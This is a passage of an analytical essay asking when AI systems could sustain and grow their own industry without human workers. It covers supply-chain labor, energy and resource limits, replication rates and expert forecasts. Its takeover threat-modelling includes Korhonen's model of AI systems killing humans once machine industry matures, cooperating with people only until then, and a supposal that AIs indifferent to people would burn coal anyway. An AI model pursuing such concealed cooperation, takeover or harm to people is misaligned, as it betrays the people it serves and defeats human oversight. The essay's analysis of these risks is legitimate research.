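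The disagreement with Binder is mostly about how quickly the remaining tasks will disappear. With fixed proportions, automating half of all tasks lets output double, automating 90% lets it grow tenfold, and automating 99% lets it grow a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes at the very end. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth has to wait until the vast majority of weak links are gone. If that takes a century, the economy will hardly seem to speed up. Binder's timeline starts after those weak links are gone.

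Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that a bottleneck may put a ceiling on output, but the economy can still grow very fast before reaching it. A 20-fold increase in output requires growth of about 6% a year if it takes 50 years, and about 35% a year if it takes ten, which is above the 30% they count as explosive. They criticize many bottleneck arguments for not specifying how high the ceiling is.

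For a takeover, the height of the ceiling matters less than what happens when people stop working. In the formula above, if the elasticity is below 1 and people do none of the remaining tasks, output falls to zero, even if it has already grown 20-fold. An economy in the middle of an industrial explosion could therefore stop if the people who do its last few tasks stopped working.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how much output a sector would lose if no human could work in it. She thinks every major sector would lose 100% today, as it would have in the year 1000, although machines now do far more. She defines three milestones and applies them separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the fabs, power stations and everything else needed to make and run the chips. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could barely keep it going by themselves,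 parity when losing all the people would hurt output no more than losing all the AI systems, and supremacy when output would go up without people. A sector may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand over its work to machines that could only just cope.

### A few people at every site

Lee's objection that the last 1% of the work is scattered all over the world is about whether workers can move. The argument for a 20-fold or 100-fold gain assumes that the people freed from one task can all do useful work on another. That is reasonable for a mine with 1,000 workers, because if robots take over 99% of the work, ten people stay and the other 990 can go to new mines.

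If 99 percent of the work at a 20-person quarry is automated, the remaining one percent is only a fifth of one job, but somebody still has to be there when it comes up. Keeping one person at a site that runs around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks. Output per worker can then rise less than fivefold, far below the theoretical hundredfold. A million such sites would need over four million people, and most of them would spend most of their time waiting.

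Fewer people would be needed if one technician drove between ten sites, provided a few hours' delay did no harm. AI systems could let small jobs pile up and send someone once a month, or close small sites and expand large ones. These methods would work better for a quarry than for a fallen power line that needs urgent repair. Lee's point is therefore a good reason to expect the number of people needed to fall more slowly than the amount of work they do, though it doesn't show how far the number would fall.

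In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guesses that a society in which an AI model directs human workers would need tens of millions of people. He says he doesn't know whether an economy in which robots do 99% of each job would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

### Counting the people behind AI

Cotra's figure of tens of millions of workers for today's AI systems is also a guess, and nobody appears to have published a count since. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the supply chain from mines and electricity to chips and finished models, but it measures how few companies control each stage, not how many people work there.

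The closest thing to a measurement concerns pay. Trammell, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, asks what happens to a dollar that someone spends on a product. Part of it goes to the maker's workers and part to its owners, and the rest pays suppliers, who divide their share in the same way. If *v* stands for the first dollar and *D* is a table of what each industry buys from the others, the total sales along the chain are

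*v* + *Dv* + *D*²*v* + *D*³*v* + …

Trammell multiplies each industry's sales by the fractions it pays to workers and to owners, then adds up the results, leaving out taxes. In a supply chain that needed no human work, owners would get 100%. For computers and electronics, owners get about 40% and workers get roughly 60%, a split that had barely changed in decades as of 2023.

The measure has flaws, and Trammell asks readers to double-check his data. The product with the highest score is usually crude oil, because so much of its price goes to whoever owns the oil field, even though extracting it still takes human labor. The line can also stay flat while tasks are being automated. If machines take over a task and it becomes cheap, its share of the cost falls and the share of the remaining human tasks rises, as Baumol's cost disease would predict.

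Still, the 60% allows a rough check on Cotra's guess. Suppose the world spends $500 billion a year on computers, buildings and power for AI. About $300 billion of this would reach workers (a little less after taxes). That would pay for ten million full-time jobs if the average worker along the chain costs $30,000 a year, or five million at $60,000.

AI systems could depend on more or fewer people than this. If a copper mine sells 1% of its copper to the AI industry, this estimate includes only 1% of its miners, but the industry would get no copper if all the miners left. That makes tens of millions plausible. However, many of the jobs are in sales, accounting and other office work, which AI systems could do themselves or do without. They could also get by with a smaller supply chain if they only replaced worn-out chips instead of doubling their numbers every year.

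*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formalizes the argument that AI systems would endanger themselves by killing the people they depend on. In its model, people restore AI systems after shocks such as disasters, and a smaller population can do less of this restoration.

Korhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, simulates the intermediate case, where AI systems have some industry of their own but not enough to survive alone. In his model, computers can draw support from human or machine industry, and machine industry needs working computers to grow. If the AI systems damage human industry too early, their computers fail before machine industry can replace it, and machine industry collapses too. If they wait until machine industry is mature, they can survive alone. His numbers are illustrative, so the model gives no dates, but it shows that AI systems with long-term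 goals would have a reason to cooperate with people while people were building the robots that could replace them.

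## Energy, raw materials and faster forms of replication

An industry that no longer needed people would still need ore, fuel and land. Nobody can manufacture more of these, so a common objection to explosive growth is that they would become scarce and expensive as robots multiplied. Each new factory would then cost more than the last, and growth would slow.

Binder tests this objection in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Worse deposits mean that a mine or well needs more equipment for each tonne it produces. He multiplies the capital those industries need and recalculates how fast the whole economy could grow. The starting point is 0.79 a year, his rate for robots working emergency hours with no construction delays:

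| What becomes harder to extract | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Everything mined or drilled | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metals hardly matter in this table because mining them takes so little of the economy's equipment. Oil and gas matter a lot.

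### Metals

Copper is the most worrying of the metals that industry uses in bulk. Miners have already used up the richest deposits, and the average ore has gone from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Halving the percentage means digging and crushing twice as much rock, so

capital per tonne, compared with today = 0.5% / new ore grade

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's wiring and machinery would take about as much copper again. By then, miners would be working ore with 0.37% copper, which would take 1.4 times today's capital per tonne. The ore grade would fall to 0.25% for an economy five times as large and 0.15% for one ten times as large, and the capital needed per tonne would rise to 2 and 3.3 times today's level. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms its own mineral grains and is dispersed within the minerals of ordinary rock. Extracting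 it might then take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Industry could use aluminium instead of copper for most electrical purposes. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and iron is also plentiful. Binder estimates that the metals together would cut the growth rate by about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings, which would make each doubling about eight days longer.

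Some rarer metals could cause more trouble, especially for robots. The strongest motor magnets contain a little dysprosium, which keeps them working at high temperatures. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. In an economy ten times as large, producing a tonne would take about seven times as much capital. The alternative is ferrite magnets, which hold about a tenth as much magnetic energy and would make a robot's joints heavier.

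A reader who asked Binder about gold and silver had calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder's table doesn't cover anything close to that case. But most gold goes into jewellery and vaults, and electronics makers use only about 300 tonnes a year. People have already mined more than 200,000 tonnes. If the electronics industry doubled every year and AI systems could take all of that gold, it would last about nine years. Silver would be a harder problem because industry already uses more than half of each year's supply, much of it in solar panels.

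### Oil and what could replace it

Metals accumulate in the economy, whereas most oil is burned. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building a second economy as large as today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that trucks and factories would burn during construction.

Binder writes in his article's main text that an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the oil, but he writes in an appendix that oil can't supply much more than a doubling. Dividing the remaining barrels by his estimate gives an economy about two and a half to three times today's size. Either way, oil would run short within the first two doublings. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large as today's. Coal could support much more growth, but Binder rules it out because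 burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate. AI systems that didn't care about people might burn it anyway, since crop failures wouldn't harm their machines.

A reader pointed out that factories already turn coal or gas into oil commercially. Binder agreed that there were plenty of substitutes. He had meant only that today's production methods couldn't continue at ten times the output.

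An economy that stopped burning fuel would run on electricity. It would need about 1.4 times as much electricity as now, although motors waste much less energy than engines. Power stations would also tie up more capital. The table gives the growth rate if a single source supplied everything, at the costs projected for 2030 unless stated otherwise:

| Energy source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
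|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Solar panels without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Solar panels with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 |

The last row shows why Binder writes that an electrified economy at present costs would take closer to two years than one to double. His headline estimates make a milder allowance for costlier energy, doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling, which reduces growth only to 0.70. If solar panels and batteries supplied the energy instead, his later deductions for construction delays would start from 0.45.

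The growth rate of 0.45, down from 0.68 without storage, is probably still too high because it assumes only four hours of batteries. A commenter objected that four hours can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. If each additional hour of storage cost as much to build as each of the first four, 12 hours would lower the growth rate to roughly 0.27, for a doubling time of about two and a half years. Cheaper kinds of battery would help, and so would doing the most energy-intensive work by day, though a factory that stops every night needs more machines for the same output.

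Resource limits therefore slow the first few doublings without stopping them, and the delay comes almost entirely from energy.

### Machines built for a fast economy

Binder's higher range of 1 to 2 a year comes from changes that could raise the figure without new technology. When he removes what only human workers need, offices account for the largest savings. For vehicles and factory buildings, his rough guess is a saving of just 10%.

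Another part of the gain comes from cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If a machine costs *P* and lasts *T* years, and the owner could earn a return of *r* a year by investing the money elsewhere, its yearly cost is

*rP* / (1 − e^(−*rT*))

A $100,000 machine that lasts 30 years may do the same work as a $60,000 machine that lasts five. If capital returns 5% a year, the durable machine costs about $6,400 a year and the shorter-lived one $13,600. At 70%, which is closer to what an automated economy would earn, the durable machine costs $70,000 a year and the shorter-lived one $43,300.

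It is uncertain how much flimsier machines could get. Binder asked an AI model, Claude, to list the main components of each type of equipment and estimate how much lighter they could be, and he acknowledges that no measurements support the figures. About half of the resulting gain comes from lighter factories and other buildings.

The historical recipes rest on better evidence because people have used them. Binder's program used American recipes from the oldest of its five years for most heavy industrial goods, and from 1987 for most machinery. He trusts the comparison most for goods that statisticians count in physical units, such as tonnes of metal or kilowatt-hours. With only those goods, and nothing that exists for human workers, the economy grows at a rate of 1.12 a year and doubles in a little over seven months.

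However, Binder didn't repeat the resource calculations for these faster economies. This matters because today's solar panels can't support such fast growth.

### Energy payback time

The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to produce as much energy as people or machines spent building it. It sets a limit on how fast an economy can grow if it builds its own energy supply. Suppose all the electricity from a set of solar farms went into building more of them, with no delays. If the payback time is *T*, the energy supply would grow at a rate of 1/*T*, so

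shortest possible doubling time = ln 2 × *T* ≈ 0.69 × *T*

Binder worked out *T* for current solar farms by following every purchase in the input-output tables back to the electricity behind it. He got 1.57 years. A farm that averages one megawatt generates 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so by this measure it takes about 13,700 megawatt-hours to build another like it. The fastest possible growth is then

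8,760 / 13,700 ≈ 0.64 a year

and the farms double in no less than 1.1 years. Studies that add up the energy in each component tend to give payback times of around a year, which would lower the limit to about eight months.

An economy also needs electricity for everything other than solar farms. Binder's economy as a whole grows at 0.48 a year on solar power, even with the offices and driver's cabs removed, compared with 1.15 on fossil fuels. To reach the central range of 1 to 2 a year, AI systems would therefore have to burn fuel or design better panels than today's.

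### Solar panels like plastic sheeting

Better solar panels look possible. Ordinary panels contain glass, metal frames and thick silicon so that they can stand outdoors for 25 years, but that durability is pointless if the energy supply will be many times larger within a year. Binder sketched a panel that only has to last a year. It is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground, like the sheeting farmers use to suppress weeds, and is held down with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very strongly, replace the silicon, and each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre.

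With present industrial processes, making a square metre would take about 4.1 million joules. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts on average, counting nights, so it would repay its energy in

4,100,000 / 40 ≈ 102,000 seconds

or a little over a day. Cables, converters, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raise the payback time to about ten days.

The factories also take energy to build. In a slow economy this hardly counts, because a factory spreads the cost over decades of production. In an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average factory is only 1/*g* old, so each panel has to carry a much larger share. The growth rate then has to satisfy

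*g* × (*T* + *gB*) = 1

where *B* measures how much energy the factories contain. Binder's figures are 10.4 days for *T* and 154 for *B* (in days squared), which gives growth of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories and process materials makes it 16 days. Even if materials took up to 12 days to travel between each pair of factories, the doubling time would stay below about a month.

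These figures describe a design on paper that AI models helped to prepare. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. More importantly, the calculation covers only energy. If energy were free, Binder's economy would still grow at only about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He also thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower to multiply than solar panels. A wafer currently spends three months in a fab, and an economy that doubled every 16 days would become about 50 times larger in that time.

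Such growth also couldn't last. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and panels like these on every square metre of land would supply about 6,000. That is a little over eight doublings from today's level, which would take four and a half months at 16 days per doubling. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the perovskite contains, would run out earlier, at around 100 terawatts, though seawater has plenty of iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

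One reader expected fusion power to beat solar if superhuman AI systems were available to develop it. Binder thinks fusion and nuclear plants would both be at a disadvantage because of their size, since a large plant produces nothing until it is finished.

### How growth could accelerate

The estimates so far have each used a fixed set of designs, but robots would become easier to make as companies learned, and growth would speed up. How soon the growth rate doubled would depend on the learning curve. In the US economy, production has to double about three times to halve the cost of a product, which is roughly the 20% learning rate that Todd assumes for robots. The number of doublings needed ranges from 1 to 10 for chemical plants and from 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware. Forethought concludes from such figures that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth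 rate doubles.

Suppose robots double once a year at first, and every three doublings cut the doubling time in half. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

so the formula gives infinitely many robots after six years. With one doubling per halving it takes two years, and with five it takes ten. Something has to intervene before then.

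One limit is room on the planet. Forethought quickly estimates that doubling times would fall below a day before robots fill the Earth. This can be checked with Binder's figures. If each robot uses one kilowatt, 6,000 terawatts can run 6 trillion of them, which is 19 doublings from a starting stock of 10 million. Over those 19 doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to about four days if it halves with every three doublings of the stock, but only to about 25 days if it halves with every five. Getting below a day requires a learning curve in the faster half of Forethought's range, or robots much smaller than a person.

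Construction delays would also limit growth. If new machines take six months to start work, making them 16 times as productive raises the growth rate from 0.49 to about 2.7 a year, less than a sixfold gain. Learning takes time too. The historical curves come from industries that had years between doublings to find out what broke. Nobody can learn in a week how a bearing will behave after a year of use, although engineers can speed up some tests by running parts hotter or harder.

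On the other hand, Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and thinks the technology these AIs invent would transform production again. The historical curves can't show how much that would help. Some acceleration seems very likely, but the idea that doubling times would keep falling smoothly to a day is much more speculative.

### Flies, rats and duckweed

Forethought's other evidence for very fast replication comes from living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Forethought therefore looks at animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense. In ideal conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

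The animals show that physics allows a complicated object to copy itself this quickly, but not that a whole industry could, because they start with ready-made food. A fruit fly eats sugar and protein that a plant and its microbes spent weeks or months making. It doesn't mine or smelt anything or build a power station, so its closure, in the sense used for the lunar factory, is low.

Rat populations grow much more slowly if we include the time needed to produce their food. Rats that double every six weeks grow at a rate of about 6 a year. Suppose they had to grow their own grain, which takes four months from sowing to harvest. The earlier formula for delays is *g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*). With *a* at 6 and *L* at a third of a year, growth drops to about 2.6 a year and the doubling time rises to 14 weeks. This rough calculation still assumes the rats have fields, tools and fertiliser without having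 to produce them.

Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they build their own solar collectors. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a day or two, and the fastest algae double in a couple of hours. A reader of Binder's work used duckweed to argue that solar equipment could also recoup the energy used to build it in a day or two. But duckweed grows this fast only in water that already contains dissolved nitrogen, phosphorus and other nutrients. It also doesn't have to supply power to anything else. Binder notes that algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold a large, rigid shape.

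Small size explains part of their speed. A small organism has more surface for its weight, so it can take in materials faster. Many machines also work faster when they are smaller, because a tool a fifth the size has a fifth as far to move. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a workshop able to make all its own tools would double in about a year. By the same estimate, running it day and night, building shorter-lived tools and shrinking everything fivefold would reduce this to about five weeks. Once there were enough copies of the tiny workshop, they could build larger machines. The engineer lists ovens and electric motors among the things that don't benefit from shrinking. Chips don't either, since their features are already about as small as anyone can make them.

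### Molecular manufacturing

This reasoning, taken to its extreme, leads to machines the size of molecules. Forethought describes them as the third stage of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed workers and robot factories. In its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill use the term "atomically precise manufacturing" and discuss the case for weekly doubling times.

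The idea comes mainly from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in the right place. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes something closer to a factory, in which rows of tiny devices in a vacuum press small groups of atoms onto a growing part. Larger devices join those parts into bigger ones, up to the size of objects a person could hold. Drexler calculated that each device could perform a million operations a second and that a system of them could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours. If the system could also make its own components, it might double within hours or days.

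Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought this was impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms moving together in a very small space. An assembler would need many fingers to control them all, and the fingers wouldn't fit because they would also be made of atoms. Atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the assembler couldn't release them.

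Drexler replied that he had never proposed using fingers to handle single atoms. His machines would bring whole molecules together, as enzymes do, and as ribosomes do when they assemble proteins in every living cell. They continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water and can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals, and asked what other chemistry Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his factories would work without water or enzymes and would guide reactions by mechanical positioning. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react in the way you want.

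Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler hadn't designed. Smalley's last objection is harder to dismiss. An enzyme surrounds a reaction and precisely adjusts its charges and shape, and Drexler had calculations but no experiments to show that a rigid tool could do the same for a wide range of products. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems could produce, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make, and it recommended experiments.

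Experiments have since shown that parts of the idea work. In 1989, researchers used the sharp tip of a microscope to move individual atoms, and in 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to remove a silicon atom from a surface and put one back. This supports Drexler on the basic principle. But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single tip placing one a second would need about 100 million times the age of the universe to assemble it. Chemists have also made an artificial molecule that strings amino acids together in a set order, as a ribosome does, but it took hours to add each one, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds around 20 a second.

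As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose molecular manufacturing system. Such a system would need a large set of reliable reactions, tools that work millions of times without damage, a way to make those tools with other tools, and a way to find and correct errors. Known physics doesn't appear to forbid any of this, but no one has a tested route from experiments with microscope tips to a working factory. Very capable AI systems could search designs much faster than people, but they would still have to test them in a laboratory.

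Molecular machines would also face limits on energy. Binder points out that their batteries would still be limited by the strength of chemical bonds, and their cables would still lose power over distance. Their energy supply would take weeks to double if they had to store electricity overnight and send it across a continent, though he can't rule out a doubling time of several days if they did all their work where the sunlight fell.

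### Engineered organisms

Another route is to modify living cells, which already work as molecular factories. Companies use engineered microbes to make insulin, enzymes and ingredients for plastics, and some mines use natural bacteria to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore. AI systems could probably extend this to many more chemicals. They could then use equipment that partly grows itself to make products that now come from large chemical plants.

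Using cells to make metals, motors and chips is much further away. Cells work in warm water and build mostly with carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Some grow small crystals or shells, but none makes a steel shaft or a processor. They are also inefficient at capturing solar energy. Crops typically store about 1% of the energy in the sunlight that reaches them, while ordinary solar panels turn over 20% into electricity.

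Simpler cells still depend on outside supplies. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. The team had made it by putting a synthetic set of genes into an existing cell. It doubled in about three hours, but it could live only in a rich broth because it couldn't make many of its own ingredients. An industry based on such cells would grow only as fast as it could produce the broth, tanks and pumps.

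## Forecasts and expert views

Few people have published a date for self-sufficient AI, and two who have are about forty years apart. In their debate in Asterisk, Cotra and Lee both forecast when AI systems and machines could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His forecast implies at least a 40% chance that it happens between about 2046 and 2076, and a 30–40% chance that it happens later.

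### What separates Cotra from Lee

Lee accepts much of what Cotra expects from AI itself, and he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities needed for self-sufficiency within ten years. His doubts are mostly about robots' bodies. He allows 10 to 20 years for mass production after the first good prototype, so even if that prototype arrived in ten years, self-sufficiency would be 20 to 30 years away. His median of 50 years must therefore include a long wait for the prototype. He suspects that steel and plastic may never match some of what a human body does. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and run on as little energy as a real one.

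He also recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and it seemed possible to extrapolate to 99.99%. It proved very hard to predict how long that would take.

Cotra expects robots to become general-purpose in the way language models did. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with purpose-built methods, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, by training on a very broad mix of text. She thinks mining, construction and machine repair could follow the same pattern. She also expects AI systems to get much better at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. She expects companies to use these abilities quickly, and wrote in January 2026 that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably not delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

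The last of these premises looks the weakest. A new fab takes about three years from groundbreaking to full production, and the makers of chipmaking equipment have long waiting lists. But Cotra's scenario requires new fabs only for growth. To keep existing plants running without people, AI systems would need robots and the skill to control them.

Replacing the people who sustain today's AI might take 60 million robots that each did half a person's work. If companies made 50,000 humanoids in 2026, output doubled every year, and each robot lasted three years, the number in service would pass 60 million in 2036. If output doubled every six months, as it has recently, this would happen in 2031. Cotra's ten-year timeline therefore doesn't require faster growth in output than robot makers have already achieved, but it does require robots that can do half a person's work in almost any job, which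 today's robots can't. Lee agrees that production and cost follow fairly predictable curves once a product works, but he doesn't think anyone can extrapolate repairability.

Cotra also sees a route that needs far fewer robots, in which superintelligent systems might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee grants that sufficiently smart AI would probably find something, but he thinks it could take decades. Nobody has a tested way to build such machines, so this part of Cotra's forecast depends almost entirely on how much superintelligence could speed up experiments.

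Cotra and Lee each named evidence that would change their mind. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, or if automation stopped spreading through the AI supply chain. Lee is watching the number of humanoids companies make, along with their capabilities, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in numbers would convince him he was wrong even if the robots weren't very good, because factories could adapt to clumsy hands by fitting bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role beside specialised machines.

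The evidence from 2026 favours Cotra on two of these points. General-purpose robot models have clearly improved, and humanoid production has grown very quickly. But many of the robots went to researchers, schools and homes, so this is not yet the kind of growth Lee means. No one has published figures showing that humanoids have become durable or easy to repair.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

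"Self-sufficient" can mean anything from barely surviving without people to doing better without them. Cotra defines three milestones within this range: adequacy, where machines could barely keep a sector going alone; parity, where losing the people would hurt no more than losing the AI systems; and supremacy, where output would rise without people.

Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. Cotra thinks yields would also fall by well over 90% without the machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner.

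Adequacy in AI production (the whole supply chain behind AI) might not be enough for AI systems to survive. Suppose the chain could make 5% as many chips as today without people. If more chips than that failed each year, the AI population would shrink. AI systems become self-sufficient only when they can replace what wears out and still have capacity left to grow. Parity doesn't guarantee self-sufficiency either, but supremacy almost certainly would. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes production supremacy as well past bare self-sufficiency. She thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

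She expects AI research to pass all three thresholds first. The resulting AI systems would learn physical skills from far less data, and production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots and other machines for it to control. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median forecasts as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the article for Redwood, an AI safety organisation, gives early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a milestone similar to production parity. That milestone is harder to reach because it also requires AI systems to be better than people at winning wars. It explicitly includes fully autonomous manufacturing and allows a brief period to repurpose robots and factories.

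Cotra may expect the physical economy to catch up in less than the roughly two and a half years between these dates. Greenblatt explains that subtracting one median date from another usually gives too long a gap. Suppose two stages each take one, two or six years, with equal probability and independently of each other. Each has a median of two years, but the median for both together is seven, because there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one takes six. Subtracting the first stage's median from the combined median would give five years for the second stage, when its median is only two.

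That would be extremely fast. Epoch AI thought three years of very strong demand might raise production to between 5 and 10 million humanoids a year, with people managing the work. To reach parity sooner, AI systems would need a workforce much smaller than the estimated 60 million, robots already in place before AI research reached parity, or much faster ways to build factories. Cotra's mid-2032 date is also bolder than her forecast in the debate, where she gave self-sufficient AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years.

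In January 2026, she gave a 5% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI would outperform the top human expert in every field by the end of the year, and a 2.5% chance that AI would be self-sufficient by then. She thought self-sufficiency would most likely come after AI had surpassed the experts, with the AI systems running everything through about 10,000 humanoid robots or by repurposing other machines. If nearly all of the 2.5% came from that route, she was giving roughly even odds that such an AI would use existing equipment to become self-sufficient within months.

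Even odds look far too high, because the robots would have to keep some power stations running from the first day and make more robots with almost no help. They are less absurd than they sound, though, because she asks only whether AI systems could survive and grow in the long run. If the number of robots started at 10,000 and doubled every year, there would be about 10 million after ten years, and a large surplus of chips could last that long.

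By August, her forecasts for particular tasks were coming true 30–50% faster than she had predicted, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The tasks involved mathematics, games, video and event planning. None required a robot, so the results support her view of AI research much more than her view of factories.

### What other forecasters predict

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has a question about general AI that includes a robotics test. A single system must pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the median forecast as mid-2030 in February 2025. In July 2026, Metaculus listed it as October 2032. A less demanding question without a robotics test had a median of August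 2028. The robotics test may account for some of the four-year difference, but the harder question also has stricter conversation and reasoning tests. Assembling a model car once is also much easier than maintaining a steelworks.

In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined median was 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that median was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second event shouldn't come 69 years after the first. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this gap as a warning about how sensitive such surveys are to framing. Both questions include physical work, but they cover only whether machines could do it, not whether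 anyone would build enough of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and people with excellent forecasting records, which 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* describes as a promising source of evidence. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the forecast could come true without any improvement in robots.

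The AI Futures Project's most carefully modelled dates are for the automation of programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. If Kokotajlo's "wild guess" about how quickly a superintelligence could mass-produce robots is right, a robot economy would follow very soon after superintelligence.

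Ege Erdil, an economic modeller, co-founded the AI training company Mechanize. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They are closer on whether AI will outperform every human expert before 2029, which Erdil gives a chance of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

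Some forecasts are written as stories. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots reach about the reliability and adoption of Waymo's 2025 taxis between 2028 and 2030, and robots take over several kinds of basic physical work over the following two years. A scenario like this describes one plausible path rather than a median forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that they had chosen 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were later.

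| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Median or range | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | About 2036 | Includes routes without humanoid robots |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | About 2076 | 10–20% chance of never |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research | 2026 | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | People may still be useful |
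| Greenblatt, in Redwood Research | 2026 | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 | One system is enough |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 | No major disruption to science; no deployment needed |
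| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms professionals in non-physical work | 2050 | Assumes it happens before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, in Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Software only |
| Denain and Rivière | April 2026 | Output of 5–10 million humanoids a year | End of 2030 | Assumes a leap in robot ability at the end of 2027 |

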